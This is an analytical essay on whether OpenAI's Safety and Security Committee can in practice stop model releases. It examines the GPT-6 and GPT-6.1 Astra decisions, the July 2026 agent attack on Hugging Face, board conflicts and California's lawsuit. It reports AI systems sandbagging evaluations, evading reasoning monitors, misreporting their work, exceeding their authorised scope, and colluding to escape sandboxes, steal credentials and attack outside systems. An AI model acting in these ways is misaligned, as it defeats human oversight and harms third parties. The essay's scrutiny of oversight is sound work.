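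Anthropic had loosened those rules in February 2026 by withdrawing its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, it did so because the world might be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. A few months later, the company was still willing to hold back parts of a valuable product. Weak written rules don't always lead to careless releases, but they give outsiders little to rely on if the managers change their minds.

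### GPT-6 Astra and a threshold that did apply

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded after only a few days of evaluations that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, and its own framework required a response. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, because of Astra's cyber abilities and its capacity to act on its own. Besides pausing work that didn't comply, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use. (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.)

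When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to add defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that seemed riskier got a version that refused more requests. OpenAI also added a monitor that could stop a task if the model appeared to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that these protections would sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work, including work on cyber defence.

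Even here, OpenAI had to use some judgement about whether the model had crossed the threshold, because the definition of Critical depends on attacking well-protected systems. In a test by OpenAI's experts, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser, but that build lacked some of the usual protections. The model then needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest real-world challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited that result to justify a lower one, so the staff deserve credit for choosing the stricter rating.

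The release also raised a concern that no threshold covers. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI disclosed these findings and released Astra anyway. The company noted that the findings came mostly from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and that it otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

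That is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI was also relying on monitoring as one of the safeguards that made a Critical model safe enough to release. A committee that can go beyond the thresholds ought to have asked about this. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor its safety overview on release day mentions the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned an October launch in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying the Journal's report, says the new model was better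 than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help.

However, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests of honesty and of what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", or whether a model keeps to the actions it has permission to take. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without first asking the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

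These two problems are worse together. Suppose somebody asks a model to fix a bug, and the model changes a live customer database without permission. If the model reports the change, the user can probably reverse it that afternoon, but if it claims to have edited only the code, the user may not find out until customers complain.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on how it reported its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". A model that stops at every obstacle to ask for permission isn't much use, but one that keeps going is more likely to do something that nobody authorised. Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by withholding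 it.

Reporters disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* described a delay, while Rai wrote that OpenAI had shelved the release. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported that OpenAI gave no new date. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

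On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. Customers would have had GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so they waited about two and a half to seven weeks for a newer model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. Bloomberg repeats the reason for withholding GPT-6.1 but gives no figures for how GPT-6.2 did on honesty or scope. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI fixed the two problems.

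### Did the thresholds permit GPT-6.1 Astra?

It is unclear whether this decision went beyond the written rules. Jain's published remarks mention a "bar" but not the Preparedness Framework. Honesty and staying within scope aren't among the framework's tracked categories, so neither has a High or Critical level. On this reading, the thresholds permitted the release and OpenAI applied a stricter standard.

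But GPT-6 Astra had been rated Critical in cybersecurity, and a more capable successor presumably was too. When OpenAI explained why it could release GPT-6 Astra, it said that safeguards for such a model had to cover unauthorised actions by the model itself, which called for "a very high standard for alignment". A successor that took such actions more often might not meet that standard. On this second reading, the framework ruled out the release, so nobody needed a power to go beyond it.

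The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" fits both readings. OpenAI could show which one is correct by publishing the model's rating and what OpenAI staff concluded about the safeguards.

It is also unclear how strict OpenAI's standard was. On the day OpenAI announced its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, the model had created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-6 Astra had stayed within scope better than its predecessor. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which may explain part of the difference. If the institute's results are a fair guide, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than a model that already had a serious problem with scope.

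### Who withheld it?

CBS News attributes the decision to the company, and Beaumont attributes it to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral". None of them mentions the SSC. Paul Christiano joined the committee the same month, but no source connects him with the decision.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's ordinary launch process worked. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, the company had promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It had also just had a summer of incidents, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Another model that exceeded its permissions would have been very embarrassing. Managers could have reached the same decision even if the committee had not existed.

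The decision does seem to have hurt OpenAI, which makes it better evidence of caution than a policy document would be. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected others to dismiss it as a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk about unsafe models. It would also be strange for a company to advertise its next product by calling it dishonest. However, the harm was limited because a replacement was less than two months away.

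Several observers welcomed the outcome but not the way OpenAI reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that outsiders need a way to find out how the company makes such decisions, and that the decisions shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process. Jackson wanted governments to assess models before release. OpenAI already has a committee that could have made this decision, and most of its members are not on the company's staff. If the committee did play a part, OpenAI could easily have answered some of this criticism by saying so.

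### The cases compared

| Case | What the thresholds required | Reason given | Who decided, according to public accounts | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two delays before May 2026** | Unclear | Unclear | The committee asked and met no pushback | Kolter's testimony documents it |
| **OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025** | Testing before release | More safety tests | OpenAI, through Altman | None documented |
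| **Claude Mythos Preview, 2026** | Unclear | Caution about a very cyber-capable model | Anthropic | Anthropic has no such committee |
| **GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026** | Strong safeguards, even for internal use | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI | None documented |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026** | Unclear | Worse than its predecessor on scope and honesty | OpenAI | None documented |

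The committee's involvement is documented only for the two delays, and almost nothing else about them is public. For the named OpenAI models, the reasons are public but the committee's role is not. No public case clearly shows the committee using the power in paragraph 11, because none combines a model within the thresholds, an objection from the committee and a release that stopped as a result.

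### Why silence proves little

No safety committee is publicly known to have stopped a model release that published risk thresholds would allow. There are at least three possible explanations. The committee may never have stopped such a release, or it may have done so privately. Managers may also withdraw doubtful models before the committee has to act because they expect it to object.

A rough calculation shows how little the silence helps to choose between them. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that all three are equally likely. If the committee does use the power in private, assume it does so once a year, and that each use has a 20% chance of becoming public. Two years without a public case then have a probability of $0.8^2 = 0.64$ under private use, and of 1 under the other two explanations. By Bayes' rule,

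$$P(\text{private use} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.64}{1 + 0.64 + 1} \approx 24\%.$$

After two years of silence, the probability of private use falls only from 33% to 24%, and the other two explanations rise to 38% each. Further silence would keep lowering the probability of private use, but it would not help distinguish an idle committee from one that managers take seriously, because both lead to silence.

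A private halt would probably stay private. Outsiders usually notice a delay only if the developer has announced a release date, as OpenAI had for its open-weight model, or if a journalist hears about it.

The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the third explanation only slightly better than the others. Managers withdrew the model themselves, but the committee may have objected in private and let the company announce the decision as its own, or it may have heard about the problem only after managers had decided. Anthropic's limits on Mythos show that managers sometimes hold a model back when no committee can make them.

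### Which disclosures would tell these explanations apart?

| Disclosure | The committee never uses the power | It uses the power in private | Managers act first because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly number of halts and conditions beyond the thresholds** | Zero | More than zero | Zero or close to it |
| **When a withheld model's test results, committee briefing and final decision came** | Managers decide without regard to the committee | The committee objects, then the release stops | Managers decide before the briefing and cite the objection they expect |
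| **Changes to launch plans** | None that anyone attributes to the committee | Mostly after its review | Mostly while staff prepare for its review |

A yearly count of how often the committee used its power to stop releases would reveal uses that weren't made public, but a count of zero could mean the committee was either idle or effective. Dates and draft plans would help more, and OpenAI could give them to an outside auditor if it didn't want to publish them.

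For GPT-6.1 Astra, a few facts would be enough: the model's rating, whether staff thought its safeguards were sufficient, when the SSC saw the test results, and whether the SSC expressed a view before managers decided. These facts would be little use to an attacker, and would be less commercially sensitive now that GPT-6.2 Astra has replaced the model.

An auditor could also compare major releases, which go to the committee, with smaller ones that don't. If teams often add safeguards shortly before a committee review but rarely do so before similar launches without one, the committee is probably having an effect. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because major launches also get more attention from the rest of the company.

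## What could leave the committee with a power it cannot use?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have an undisputed right to halt a release and still have little effect on what the company does. Its members might never hear about a danger or might not want to act on it, staff and investors might refuse to accept a halt, and managers might launch a model without asking the committee. A model could also cause harm before anybody proposes to release it.

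### The right to decide and control over the decision

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a superior may overrule a subordinate's choice of project, but she has to know enough about the projects to do it. She learns which is best for her with probability $E$, and he learns which is best for him with probability $e$. If she is informed, she chooses. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a project picked blindly could be terrible and his is usually tolerable for her. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

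$$(1-E)\,e,$$

although she has all the formal authority. Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Both are likely at a company that launches products constantly and has part-time directors.

If the committee knows too little about a model to judge it, it can refuse the release, which is better than choosing blindly. But if it refused every model it hadn't looked into itself, it would stop nearly every release, so it will often rely on what staff tell it.

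How much this matters depends on how candid management is. Suppose managers tell the committee about a share $a$ of the serious dangers they know of, and the committee discovers a share $E$ for itself. If the two are independent, it learns of

$$E + (1-E)\,a.$$

With very candid managers ($a = 0.9$), raising $E$ from 10% to 50% increases the total from 91% to 95%. With managers who report only half of the dangers, the same change increases it from 55% to 75%. A committee's own sources of information therefore help most when it has least reason to trust management, but it may not be able to tell when that is.

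### Part-time members and no known staff

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The OpenAI Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, and the hires the campaign identified supported grantmaking and general operations. It also had no chief executive. During *Musk v. Altman*, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers and may not have had the SSC in mind, but his description is odd because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

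The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and claims that the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. The text doesn't support this. Paragraph 13 instead requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, the people and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. It doesn't mention the SSC, and the company could comply even if the Foundation used everything it received for grantmaking.

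Paragraph 13 still gives the nonprofit a fairly strong right to the company's resources, which expressly include its employees and AI models. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company can't end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent. So if the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's board could probably fix that whenever it wanted to. Borrowed employees, however, would later return to the managers whose launches they had questioned.

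The committee may not need a staff when it already knows which report to ask for, because board committees generally rely on the company's employees and outside experts, and Kolter and Christiano can read a technical report themselves. But a member with another job is unlikely to spend a week looking through test logs in case something is wrong.

Even full-time experts can struggle with that work. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

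### The evaluators who arrived in November 2026

OpenAI has since given more outsiders access. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners. An embedded assessor works inside the developer with some of its internal data, instead of testing a finished model from outside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs.

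The four agreements differ a lot in their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of them, and thezvi compares all four.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
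| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

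Many safety researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that nobody has yet agreed on standards for this work.

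Restricting conversations with employees could be a serious problem, because employees can point to tests that nobody wrote up, and the restrictions may also discourage them from coming forward. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the METR investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. All three considered the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against their former employer, but they also know how it handles outside reviewers.

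Apollo Research did get some useful protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee told the assessors, the assessors can publish that it declined. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide that something is missing, even if readers can't learn what it is.

The programme could give the SSC evidence that managers haven't written, but it wouldn't give the committee a staff. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of such evaluators. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, comes closer because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. The schedule is also too slow for individual launches. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after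 it announced the programme, long before any of the four evaluators could have reported on their new work. The committee could make the assessments more useful by asking for interim findings and for the passages that OpenAI removes from the published reports.

### Directors with two jobs

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If none of the original four SSC members has left, three of the committee's five members also sit on the company's board, and they could outvote Kolter and Christiano. Critics of the restructuring told CalMatters that the for-profit company could end up in charge in several ways, even though the nonprofit nominally controls it.

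In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, a director on both boards is likely to be better informed than an outsider. But such a director may also come to want what management wants, which would give the committee less reason to use what the director knows.

Someone who owns part of an OpenAI supplier could gain from OpenAI's faster growth without owning any of its shares. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and SSC member Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, a chipmaker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that buy OpenAI's products, though neither is known to sit on the SSC.

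None of this shows that any member has voted badly. D'Angelo was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, which is better evidence of independence than most directors have. The mission-only rule also requires the company's directors to ignore commercial interests on safety questions. Under paragraph 21, those who serve on both boards must take annual training in distinguishing their duties to each, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers give that training.

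Shareholders have some power over these directors as well. Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that a two-thirds vote can remove directors of the company, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of its board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation still owns 26%, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal:

$$\frac{66.7}{100-26} \approx 90\%.$$

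That is a high bar, and it would fall only to about 83% if new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 20%. A director whom shareholders removed for being cautious would still keep a seat on the Foundation's board, and with it the right to sit on the SSC. Pressure from colleagues seems more likely to matter, because the same people serve on both boards and most of them are accountable for the company's growth.

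The simplest remedy would be to replace some of the directors who sit on both boards. The memorandum required only one director besides the SSC's chair to serve on the nonprofit's board alone, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

### What happened when the board dismissed Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were D'Angelo, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave few details. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned the same day.

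Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the right to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, as well as Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days, the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and of those who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

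Altman's return after the board fired him is the best evidence that people without a vote can undo a decision at OpenAI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior gets her way. OpenAI's directors had formal authority and had made up their minds, but they couldn't make employees stay at a company Altman didn't run.

A halted release would probably provoke less resistance than the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive did. Employees would keep their leader, and most could expect the model, or a better one, to come out a few months later. The committee could also explain its decision more easily than the directors could explain theirs, by naming a failed safeguard or a test that staff should repeat. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, so it wasn't a dispute over a launch.

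Employees would not always side with the people who want to launch, either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Staff who believe this might threaten to leave if managers ignored a halt.

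The danger would be greatest if the committee stopped a flagship model just before a stock market listing, when a delay could cost employees a lot of money. The committee's two known delays met no pushback, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they cost enough to provoke any. A committee that expected a revolt might also ask for a smaller delay than it thought necessary. Nobody would then need to resist it openly, and the record would show no conflict.

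### A test that skipped the safety board

Before OpenAI had the SSC, a joint panel with Microsoft called the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve important releases of OpenAI's models. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes two occasions on which OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the panel had approved.

In the winter of 2022, the nonprofit's board was discussing three contested additions to GPT-4. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the joint panel had approved all three. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Altman may have been careless or misinformed rather than deceptive, but a director who accepted his word would have been wrong about the other two.

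The second was Microsoft's test of an early version of GPT-4 with users in India, before OpenAI had released the model. The Deployment Safety Board had not approved the test in advance. Hagey reports that the independent directors learned of this only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after an hours-long board meeting. Microsoft later acknowledged running a small test without the panel's prior review.

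The test in India matters more for the SSC. The model was already in use before the panel had any argument about whether it was safe. A partner company made the decision, and the test was small enough that people might honestly disagree about whether it was a release. The SSC's power could fail in the same way if managers decided that a preview for one large customer didn't need the committee's attention.

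The SSC is in a stronger position than the old panel in some respects. Two attorneys general have its authority in writing, and its chair can attend the company's board meetings. But the directors in 2022 attended those meetings themselves and still missed the test in India. OpenAI could rely less on honest briefings if its systems blocked outside access to a new model until someone recorded the committee's decision or the reason the model didn't need one. An engineer could still bypass the block, but would find it hard to do so by accident.

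### The attack that came before any release

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, were running inside OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 1,200 of the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Not For Private Gain's September review reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures, an outside investigation and press reports.

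| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **12 May** | Agents start using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems |
| **27 June** | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| **4 July** | The agents crash an internal server |
| **7 July** | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumes its cyber evaluations |
| **Mid-July** | About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face |
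| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| **21 July** | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these evaluations.

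Someone at OpenAI decided on 27 June not to stop the evaluation, and someone decided to resume testing by 7 July. No release was being proposed, but a committee that knew about the message board and the crashed server could have objected to either decision.

The committee's oversight of model development under paragraph 9 probably covers such decisions, even if it doesn't include the right to stop a particular evaluation. The committee could at least have required that dangerous evaluations run only with monitoring on, and asked for proof.

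The committee can also influence testing indirectly. Paragraph 11 doesn't limit it to halting a release because of a danger in the model itself, so it could block the next release until OpenAI had repaired its sandboxes. That would give managers who want to launch a strong reason to fix their testing. This would work better after a first incident than before one, and it would make users wait for a model that might be safe.

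Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether OpenAI had told the SSC about the earlier failures, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, so the members have a reason to ask what they should have heard in May and June, though they may also have to judge their own oversight.

The committee's part in the training pauses that followed is just as unclear. After the August pause, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, but in late September it again stopped training its latest models, citing safety concerns. OpenAI publicly describes the pauses as the company's decisions. The committee may have demanded them, approved them or only heard about them. This matters because managers can end a pause when they want if the decision to pause was theirs.

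### What the memorandum lets others enforce

If the company ignored a halt, the nonprofit could sue it under the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or replace the company's directors. But either decision would rest with the nonprofit's board, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company. Not For Private Gain has asked whether that board has its own lawyers. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

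California's attorney general could also take a dispute under the memorandum to San Francisco's Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fine or other penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what to order. The attorney general's best bargaining tool in 2025 was the threat to object to the restructuring, and he can't easily use it now that the restructuring is complete.

He would also need to find out that something had gone wrong. The nonprofit must tell him in advance about material changes to the SSC's authority, but ignoring the committee wouldn't change its formal authority. Paragraph 20 lets him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine a change of control and certain other transactions that require 21 days' notice. A decision to release a model isn't one of these, and OpenAI has no stated duty to publish the committee's decisions.

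The attorneys general could still ask for more. In 2025 Not For Private Gain proposed that they require written records, made when the SSC takes important decisions, showing how it reached them and that it considered only the mission. In 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. A state lawyer can raise these issues with OpenAI at a quarterly meeting without going to court, though the company may give only a general answer.

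### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but not to enforce the committee's power. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI had inadequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If a court agrees, that would be a bad sign for the SSC, because a company that withholds incident details from a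 state with subpoena powers might also withhold them from five part-time directors.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

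The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted the people who saw a misleading statement. For safety, an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties or the forfeited profits.

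The lawsuit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the memorandum, which the complaint's introduction doesn't mention. Bonta didn't need to rely on the memorandum, because its paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in other litigation. He may have preferred the general laws because they cover testing directly and carry penalties, whereas to win under paragraph 11 he would have to show that OpenAI had taken away or ignored the committee's authority. An attack that happened while the committee still had all its formal powers doesn't show that.
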